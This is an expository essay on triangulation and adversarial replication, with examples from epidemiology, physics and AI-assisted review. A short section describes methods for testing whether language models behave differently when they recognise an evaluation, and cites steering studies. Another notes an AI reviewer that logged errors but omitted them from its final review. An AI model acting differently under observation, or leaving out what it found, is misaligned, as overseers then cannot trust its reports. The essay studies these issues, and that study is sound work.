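Marcus Munafò and George Davey Smith argued in a 2018 commentary in *Nature* that science needs triangulation as well as replication, because repeating a biased study repeats its bias. New data reduce random error but not the bias, so further studies make a wrong answer look more certain.

Applying several statistical techniques to one dataset does not solve this problem either, and Lawlor and colleagues do not count it as triangulation. If nobody recorded the participants' diets, then regression, matching similar people and weighting them all fail to adjust for diet, and all three may give the same wrong answer. Trying several techniques can still show whether a result depends on the assumptions of one of them.

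*On triangulation in experimentation* (2019), a response to the *Nature* commentary, asks whether laboratory biologists already do this routinely. Many use several methods, but that alone does not meet the five conditions. They also have to work out how each method could mislead them and choose the others accordingly.

### Smoking in pregnancy and birthweight

Women who smoke during pregnancy have lighter babies. Smoking might be the cause, or smokers might differ from other women in income, diet or genes. Researchers can use three different methods to test whether smoking is the cause.

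The simplest method is to compare smokers with non-smokers in a cohort, a large group of people whose records researchers can follow. Juárez and Merlo (2013), in *Revisiting the Effect of Maternal Smoking during Pregnancy on Offspring Birthweight*, did this for 677,922 Swedish births. They adjusted for the mother's age, marital status and several other factors, but could not adjust for every difference between smokers and non-smokers.

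They then compared siblings whose mother had smoked in one pregnancy but not in another. The siblings share a mother, so her genes and upbringing cannot explain a difference between them. This method has different weaknesses. A mother who gives up smoking may also improve her diet, which would exaggerate the effect. Mistakes in recording who smoked also matter more when comparing siblings, and usually make the effect look smaller.

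The third method uses genes as a natural experiment. People inherit genetic variants at random from their parents, so a variant is largely unrelated to income or diet. One variant, in the gene CHRNA5, makes smokers smoke more. Yang, Millard and Davey Smith (2019), in *Proxy gene-by-environment Mendelian randomization study confirms a causal effect of maternal smoking*, tested whether it affected the birthweight of participants in UK Biobank, a large health study. They did not have the mothers' genetic data, so they used the participants' own as a stand-in. If the variant reduces birthweight by making mothers smoke more, it should do so only when the mother smoked. If it acts in some other way, it should also reduce the birthweight of non-smokers' children.

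| Method | Difference in birthweight | Main biases and their likely direction |
|---|---|---|
| Cohort | −221 g for light smokers, −303 g for heavy smokers | Smokers differ in other ways (exaggerates) |
| Siblings | −162 g for light smokers, −226 g for heavy smokers | Other habits change too (exaggerates); wrong records of smoking (understates) |
| Genetic variant | −18 g per copy if the mother smoked, −2 g if she did not | The child's genes only partly reveal the mother's (understates); grouping people by whether their mothers smoked (uncertain) |

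The 18 g figure is not comparable with the others because it is the effect of a variant that makes smokers smoke somewhat more, not the effect of smoking versus not smoking. The 2 g among non-smokers' children could easily be due to chance.

The sibling comparison is weaker than it seems. Juárez and Merlo describe a sample of 28,768 mothers who each smoked in at least one pregnancy and not in another. But they record smoking for only 7,682 of the children, so most of these mothers cannot have reported smoking in any pregnancy. They seem to have counted a missing answer as a change of habit. Their statistical model can then draw partly on comparisons between different mothers, so the sibling estimates may retain some of the cohort's bias.

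The genetic result does not have this problem, and differences in income would not easily explain why the variant matters only when the mother smoked. All three methods rely on reports of whether the mother smoked, but recording some smokers as non-smokers would make the effect look smaller than it is, so such errors can't have created it. Together, the methods make a strong case that smoking reduces birthweight, though the size of the reduction remains uncertain. According to Juárez and Merlo, randomised studies have also confirmed that the effect is causal.

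The same approach has cast doubt on another supposed effect of smoking in pregnancy, attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) in the child. The review *Prenatal smoking, alcohol and caffeine exposure and offspring externalizing disorders* discusses seven large studies that found the link and could also account for family differences, for example by comparing siblings. Six concluded that family differences were the most likely explanation. Thapar, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Prenatal Smoking Might Not Cause Attention-Deficit/Hyperactivity Disorder*, studied children conceived with donated eggs or embryos, who are not genetically related to the women who carried them. The smokers' babies were still lighter, by 292 g, but smoking had no clear link with ADHD. Few of these women had smoked, so the ADHD result is weak evidence on its own.

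### Perrin's thirteen routes to one number

The classic success of this approach comes from physics. In the early twentieth century, some scientists still doubted that atoms existed. The French physicist Jean Perrin argued that they did, partly by collecting different methods of determining Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a standard quantity of a substance (about 2 grams of hydrogen, for example). *Towards a Mutually Beneficial Integration of History and Philosophy of Science* counts thirteen methods, three of which came from Perrin's own experiments on tiny grains suspended in liquid.

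In one experiment he counted grains at different heights. Gravity pulls them down while collisions with molecules scatter them, so they thin out with height as the atmosphere does. If there are n₀ grains at one level and n at a height h above it, then

N = RT ln(n₀/n) / (mgh)

where R is the gas constant, T the temperature, g the acceleration due to gravity, and m the mass of a grain minus the mass of the liquid it displaces. In another experiment he measured how far grains of radius r wandered in time t. If x² is the average squared distance in one direction and η the liquid's viscosity,

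N = RTt / (3πηr x²)

Both formulas depend on the radius of the grains, but the first depends on its cube because it uses the grains' mass. If Perrin had overestimated the radius by 5%, the first method would have given a value of N about 14% too low and the second a value about 5% too low, so the results would have disagreed.

Other methods started from the viscosity of gases, the blue of the sky, or the helium that radium gives off, and did not involve grains. A mistake about the grains could not affect the radium measurement, and if there were no molecules to count, these phenomena would have no obvious reason to give the same number. Wrong methods could have been off by a factor of a thousand, but the values in Perrin's book *Les Atomes* (1913) all lie between about 6.0 × 10²³ and 7.5 × 10²³. The modern value is 6.02 × 10²³.

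The agreement between Perrin's methods was much better evidence that molecules exist than it was for the exact value of Avogadro's number. The four methods that used suspended grains gave values between 6.5 × 10²³ and 6.9 × 10²³, all too high, so they may have shared an error. Philosophers still disagree about how much of Perrin's case rested on the agreement.

### Forced diversity in evidence

Triangulation applies forced diversity to evidence. A researcher deliberately chooses methods that should go wrong in different circumstances, which keeps Littlewood and Miller's covariance term small or makes it negative. Epidemiologists have an advantage over software engineers because they can often predict how a method will be biased. They can often predict that a cohort study will exaggerate the harm of smoking, and why, whereas engineers can seldom predict which inputs will be hard for a team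 that uses Pascal.

Such predictions can be wrong, and biases that seem unrelated may have the same cause. Lawlor and colleagues give an example about cholesterol and heart disease. One could estimate cholesterol's effect from a randomised trial of statins, which lower cholesterol, or from variants in the gene HMGCR, which also lower it. One method is an experiment and the other uses inheritance, but these variants act in the same way as statins. If statins also protect the heart in some other way, both estimates will wrongly include that benefit in cholesterol's effect. Genetic variants that act through a different biological pathway would be a better choice.

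Methods may also measure different quantities. Trials, cohorts and genetic studies have each been used to estimate how much lower blood pressure reduces heart disease. The genetic estimate was the largest and the trial estimate the smallest, although the known biases should have produced the opposite pattern. Lawlor and colleagues attribute the difference to duration, since the trials lasted about five years on average and the cohorts 13, while people have their genes for life. This explanation is reasonable, but researchers could probably find some difference in timing to reconcile almost any set of results.

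They were more cautious about whether high blood sugar in pregnancy makes babies heavier. They worked out which method should show the largest effect if late pregnancy matters most, and which should if the effect builds up over time. The results matched neither pattern, so they called for more evidence.

Weak methods cause a different problem. Suppose a method has a 20% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% chance of a false alarm. If it finds nothing, someone who was 50% confident in the effect should now be 46% confident. A method with the same false alarm rate but a 90% chance of detecting the effect would reduce confidence to about 10%. It would therefore be a mistake to give the two results equal weight. Yang and colleagues, for instance, found little evidence that smoking in pregnancy affects the child's body mass index in adulthood, but warned that many of their estimates were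 imprecise. *Effects of maternal and paternal smoking on offspring cardiometabolic risk factors*, a 2026 study that used data on up to 564,160 people, found tentative evidence of such an effect, and clearer evidence of an effect on waist-to-hip ratio.

Researchers who decide how to handle conflicting results after seeing them can favour the methods that gave the answer they wanted. *A guide for planning triangulation studies to investigate complex causal questions* (Treur, Lukas and colleagues, 2024) recommends registering the plan beforehand, including the results to expect if the effect is real and if it is not. It describes a study by van de Weijer and colleagues of whether longer education improves wellbeing. The team decided in advance to blame confounding or reverse causation if its methods did not give consistent, significant results. One method had low statistical power, so its result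 only had to point in the same direction as the others.

Treur and colleagues compare the total evidence to a reservoir, with each result adding or removing water according to its weight. The comparison works if the methods' biases are unrelated. If two methods share a bias, the second should add much less water than the first.

### Testing a claim about an AI model

Suppose an AI agent reports that a language model refuses harmful requests more often when it recognises that it is being tested. Ten more agents could repeat the experiment and get the same result for the same wrong reason, so using three different methods would be a better check.

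A behavioural trial would present each request twice, once worded like a test and once like ordinary use, and count the refusals for each wording. The test wording might also make the harm more obvious, which would exaggerate the effect of sounding like a test.

In activation steering, researchers find a pattern in the model's internal activity that distinguishes tests from ordinary use, then strengthen or weaken it while the model answers. The wording of the request stays the same, but the pattern may represent other things besides testing. Strong steering can also break the model, and a careless scorer might count its empty answers as refusals. Both problems would probably exaggerate the effect too.

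The third method is to train two copies of the model, one with documents about safety tests and one without. If the claim is true, the wording of the request should affect the second copy less. This method is more likely to understate the effect, because the second copy may learn about tests from other text. It is also by far the most expensive method, so there may be only one copy of each kind, and the copies might differ by chance.

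All three methods share the same requests, definition of a refusal, and scorer. If the scorer mistakes polite warnings for refusals, every result may be wrong. A researcher could reduce the risk of shared errors by writing a second set of requests and having people score some answers without knowing which condition they came from. If one agent designed all three experiments, somebody else should check its list of biases, because the agent may have overlooked the same bias each time.

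*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) combines methods in this way to study whether a model's internal representation of being tested makes it write that it is being tested. Steering Olmo3 and Qwen3 models towards the representation made such statements more common, according to a judge that scored the answers. The largest increase was over three times as great in a 7-billion-parameter Olmo3 model as in a 32-billion-parameter one. The researchers also steered versions of the Olmo3 models saved at four stages of training, and found some effect in all of them, even before the models had learned to act as assistants. Together, the results suggest that the representation influences what the models write and does not depend on the later training.

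The evidence about training is weaker than the evidence about steering. For each stage, the researchers report the largest effect among the layers and strengths they tried, and the largest of many noisy measurements will usually be above zero even if steering does nothing. Saved versions of the model also differ in everything it learned between them, so comparing them is not the same as removing particular documents.

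*Behavioral Couplings* (2026) changes the training more directly, by fine-tuning models (training them further) in a way that linked two behaviours. Steering a fine-tuned model towards the first behaviour then also produced the second. When the researchers steered a Qwen3.5-9B model without this fine-tuning, the second behaviour never appeared at any layer or strength they tested. Steering alone would have shown that the behaviours were linked, but not that the fine-tuning had linked them. Each condition used only one answer to each of ten questions, so a behaviour that occurs 26% of the time would still be absent from all ten about one time in twenty.

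## Replication by agents told to refute a result

Triangulation needs several methods and often new data. Giving a second agent the first agent's derivation and asking it to find a mistake usually takes less work. In adversarial replication, the second agent is rewarded for finding an error in a result, not for producing its own answer. A person may be rewarded with money or reputation, while an AI agent may receive a score during training or just an instruction that treats finding an error as success.

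| Method | What the second party sees | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral rederivation | The question and the data, but not the first derivation | An answer, whatever it is |
| Peer review | The finished paper, often without the data or code | A fair judgement of whether to publish |
| Adversarial collaboration | Everything, shared with an opponent | A test whose result both sides accept |
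| Adversarial replication | The result, derivation, data and code | A demonstrated error |

Robert Wood did adversarial replication when he secretly removed the prism from the N-ray apparatus. Adversarial collaboration is slower and needs two people who disagree. In 2010 Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton reported that Americans' day-to-day happiness stopped rising with income at about $75,000 a year. In 2021 Matthew Killingsworth found that it kept rising well beyond that. Kahneman and Killingsworth then reanalysed Killingsworth's data together, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter. In 2023 they reported that happiness kept rising with income for most people but levelled off at around $100,000 for roughly the unhappiest fifth, so both men had been partly right. A critic whose only aim was to refute Killingsworth would have had little reason to look for an explanation that fitted both studies.

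### Why one objection can outweigh a vote

One valid counterexample refutes a general claim, however many derivations support it, and it is often much easier to check than the claim. In 1769 Leonhard Euler proposed a conjecture which implies that no fifth power is the sum of four positive fifth powers. In 1966 Leon Lander and Thomas Parkin found by computer that

27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵

Anyone can confirm this in a few minutes, but if the conjecture had been true, experts might have needed months to check a proof.

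An agent told to refute a result can also choose its tests. When coding agents repeated the launch interceptor experiment, 18 of the 48 programs seem to have shared a fault that 200 random tests had only an 8% chance of exposing. An agent that suspected the programs were using the wrong circle could have exposed the fault with a single test on three points almost in a straight line.

A single counterexample cannot refute most empirical claims. For example, a town where unemployment rose does not refute the claim that a reform reduced unemployment on average. But a critic can show that the derivation contains an error, such as code that counted some people twice, and anyone can rerun the corrected code. Such an error invalidates the derivation but not necessarily the claim, because the corrected estimate may be much the same.

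### Critics with the author's blind spots

A critic who misunderstands the problem in the same way as the author will not see the mistake. The best early evidence comes from software testing, in which testers also try to make a program fail. In *An empirical comparison of software fault tolerance and fault elimination*, Shimeall and Leveson (1991) compared five ways of finding faults in eight versions of one program: voting, testing, reading the code, automatic analysis of how data move through it, and run-time assertions, which are checks that programmers write into the program. They found that extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults behind correlated failures, and Knight and Leveson cited the study in reply to their critics.

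Voting was no replacement for testing either. *An experiment in software fault elimination and fault tolerance*, Shimeall's thesis, reports that voting among untested programs may not improve reliability enough for important systems, and that most of the detected faults were each caught by only one of the five techniques. A critic that both reads and tests the code should therefore find more faults than a critic that does only one.

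In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six language models judged their own and each other's wrong answers to questions about medical images. Every model accepted its own errors more readily than the other models' errors, even after the researchers adjusted for how lenient each judge was and how readily the judges accepted each model's errors overall.

A critic built on the same model as the author can still be useful. *VeriHarness* (2026) points out that the critic has a narrower job. It can concentrate on one claim, looking up a source or recomputing a number that the author may never have checked. It can also compare several attempts at the same task and investigate where they differ.

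*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) measured what a different model adds to a review. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 30 pieces of work, including code and tutorials, each with five planted errors. Two separate reviews by Claude together found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 were not significantly worse than the mixed pair, so GPT-5.4 may just have been the better reviewer. A cheaper model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did no better than Claude.

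The planted errors may not resemble the mistakes Claude makes on its own, so the experiment could understate the benefit of using another model. The evidence is also fairly weak, because Song had no raw output from the Claude reviews and had to exclude one run of self-reviews as unreliable.

### Counterexamples from language models

Programming contests let researchers test automatically whether models can refute wrong work. In *Can Language Models Falsify?*, Sinha, Goel and colleagues (2025) collected 324 incorrect programs from the contest site Codeforces. They favoured programs that had passed many tests, especially those that had passed all the official ones before another contestant found an input that broke them. For each program, a model had to write code that printed a valid input on which the program failed. The researchers then ran the incorrect program and a correct one on that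 input and compared the outputs.

The best model, OpenAI's o3-mini, succeeded on fewer than 9% of the programs, although, judging by its contest rating, it could solve about 48% of the problems. Showing it the correct solution raised its success rate only to 9.3%, so knowing the right method evidently did not make it easy for the model to find the error in someone else's.

These figures probably overstate the gap between solving and refuting. The 48% is an estimate from ratings, and the researchers deliberately chose programs that were hard to break, excluding the 14% of candidates that failed on randomly generated inputs. The models also date from early 2025, and current ones are much stronger, so 9% is not a reliable estimate of today's rate.

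The failure that matters most for rederivation is a mistake in the critic's own solution. Sinha and colleagues asked models to write their own simple solution and search for inputs on which it disagreed with the incorrect program, which amounts to back-to-back testing. On average, 35% of attempts ended with a false counterexample, and 86% of those were caused by a mistake in the model's own solution. A critic that relies on its own answer can easily mistake its error for the author's, but here the automatic check rejected every false counterexample.

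The check can be even stricter in mathematics, because a computer can verify proofs written in the language Lean. *Learning to Disprove* (2026) trains one model to propose a counterexample and another to prove in Lean that it works. The pair solved 49.8% of the validation problems on the first attempt, compared with 25.4% for the best existing model.

A verified counterexample may expose only a fault in a conjecture's wording. The fault is worth correcting, but the idea behind the conjecture may still be sound. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) examined models' attempts at randomly sampled conjectures. Some counterexamples, such as the trivial group, which has a single element, were so simple that the mathematicians who posed the conjectures could hardly have meant to include them. The models' explanations sometimes included a note that the counterexample refuted the conjecture "exactly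 as stated", followed by a list of amendments that would exclude it.

### A system named after Popper

*Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes POPPER, a system of language-model agents named after Karl Popper, the philosopher who held that science advances by trying to refute hypotheses. Given a hypothesis such as "gene ZAP70 regulates the production of interleukin-2", one agent proposes a measurable consequence. A second model rejects tests that have little to do with the hypothesis. Another agent then runs the test and reports a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme if there is no effect.

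POPPER converts each p-value into an e-value, which measures evidence in a form that can be multiplied from test to test:

e = κ × p^(κ − 1), where κ is between 0 and 1

If there is no effect, e averages at most 1. The running product then has at most a 10% chance of ever reaching 10, so the system can stop testing and accept the hypothesis as soon as the product reaches that threshold. In the ZAP70 example, whose figures match κ = ½, the first test gave p = 1 and e = 0.5. The second gave p = 0.0088 and e = 5.3, which raised the product to 2.7. A later test with p = 0.00047 raised it to about 31.

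Across three sets of hypotheses, POPPER accepted 58% to 64% of the true ones and 8% to 10% of those tested on shuffled data, where no real relationship remained. Without the check for relevance, the false acceptance rate rose to 30% or more on the two sets about genes. Nine human experts achieved similar accuracy on one set but took almost ten times as long. Nine people are too few to rule out a moderate difference in accuracy.

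POPPER's agents try to refute the null hypothesis that the gene has no effect, so they succeed when they find support for the researcher's idea. This is not adversarial replication, despite POPPER's name. POPPER's failure to accept a hypothesis also doesn't refute it, because POPPER failed to accept about 40% of the true ones.

### AI reviewers and planted errors

In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) tested twelve AI reviewers on 30 recent preprints, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. They planted 357 errors, from slightly misquoted figures to conclusions that contradicted the abstract. The table gives detection rates for some of the reviewers on the astrophysics papers.

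| Reviewer | Citations | Numbers | Mathematics | Other errors | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, detailed instructions | 21% | 79% | 55% | 58% | 53% |
| The same, able to run code and fetch papers | 27% | 91% | 71% | 56% | 61% |
| GPT-5.5, detailed instructions | 18% | 80% | 76% | 73% | 61% |
| Skepthical, several models and compulsory checks | 47% | 80% | 74% | 82% | 71% |

Tools helped most where a program could settle the question. Skepthical, which Zubeldia and colleagues built themselves, has to retrieve and read the cited papers, and it found far more citation errors than the others. It lost this advantage on the machine-learning papers, where GPT-5.5 alone found 81% of all errors and Skepthical found 77%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

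The choice of model mattered even more. With a one-sentence request for a referee report, GPT-5.5 found 60% of the astrophysics errors, Claude 37% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 12%. Detailed instructions on what to check raised Claude to 53% and Gemini to 37%, but barely changed GPT-5.5's result.

Detection was much lower in *ProReviewer* (2026), where the best reviewer reported 27% of the errors planted in 115 papers, one per paper. The two studies are not directly comparable, because the errors in *ProReviewer* affected findings, results or conclusions, and its reviewers used different models. The reviewer had recorded some of the missed errors in its working log but left them out of the final review. A critic whose task is to refute the paper would have more reason to report them.

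Planted errors can also make a critic look better than it is. *sciwrite-lint* (2026), an automatic checker, found 67 of 68 planted faults in citations and cross-references with no false alarms. When the full system ran on real papers, Claude Sonnet judged 379 of its flags and rated 14% true, 60% false and 26% uncertain. Many flags were false because the system searched for references by title alone.

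### How many flagged results are really wrong

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 results are wrong. A critic objects to 60% of the wrong results and, mistakenly, to 15% of the right ones. It therefore flags 60 wrong results and 135 right ones, and the proportion of flagged results that are really wrong is

60 / (60 + 135) = 31%

Of the 805 results that pass, 40 are wrong, or about 5%. The critic has halved the error rate among accepted results, but more than two-thirds of its objections are mistaken. If half of all results had been wrong, 80% of the flagged ones would be wrong, but so would 32% of those that passed.

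Flagging a result if any of several critics objects finds more errors but also produces more false alarms. The next table assumes the critics err independently. In the last two rows, somebody checks each objection, accepts all valid ones and rejects 90% of the false ones.

| Procedure | Results flagged | Flagged results that are wrong | Passed results that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One critic | 195 | 31% | 5.0% |
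| Three critics | 441 | 21% | 1.1% |
| One critic, objections checked | 74 | 82% | 4.3% |
| Three critics, objections checked | 134 | 70% | 0.7% |

If three critics share all their blind spots, they still find only 60 of the wrong results. If their false alarms are still independent, only 15% of their unchecked flags are correct.

A detection rate of 60% is realistic for the better models on planted errors, but the 15% false alarm rate is invented. The calculation needs the proportion of sound results that attract a false objection, and published false alarm rates often measure something else. For most of the reviewers that Zubeldia and colleagues tested, fewer than 10% of the clear objections to unaltered papers were false, but a review can make many objections. If it makes ten, and each independently has a 5% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or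 40%.

### Rewards, raw data and a judge

The reward itself can create false objections. Suppose a critic gains one point for each objection that the judge accepts and loses c points for each one that the judge rejects. If it thinks an objection has probability p of being accepted, objecting pays when

p − (1 − p)c > 0, or p > c / (1 + c)

If false objections carry no penalty, the critic should raise every objection it can think of. With a penalty of one point, it should object only if it is more than 50% confident, and with a penalty of three, more than 75%. Asking again for errors can also lead a critic to object too readily, even without an explicit reward. Song reports an earlier experiment in which a further round of review by the same model produced 62% more false objections and found no more of the real errors.

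The critic also needs the raw data and the code. If it reads only the finished paper, it may not be able to tell that the author dropped half the records or invented a number. But access to the data lets it try one analysis after another until the result disappears, just as an author might search for a favourable one. POPPER guards against this by showing the agent that designs the tests only the names and descriptions of the data. A critic could likewise read the code, then state its objection and the result that would support it before running a new analysis.

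Checking objections reduces false alarms more than anything else in the table, so a critic should have to put each objection in a form that someone else can check. For a program, this could be an input on which it fails. For a data analysis, it could be a corrected line of code and the change it makes to the estimate, and for a citation, it could be the passage that contradicts the claim. Some legitimate objections can't be put in such a form. For example, no program can settle whether an analysis of red cards should adjust for players' positions, because that depends on the research question.

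Somebody other than the author and the critic has to decide disputed cases. Zubeldia and colleagues used three models from different companies to judge whether a reviewer had found a planted error, and the three agreed at once in 93.5% of cases. The task was fairly easy because the judges had a description of the error. A judge of a new result has no such description, and three models may accept the same bad argument. Having the judge rerun the code or read the cited source is safer than having it choose the more convincing side.
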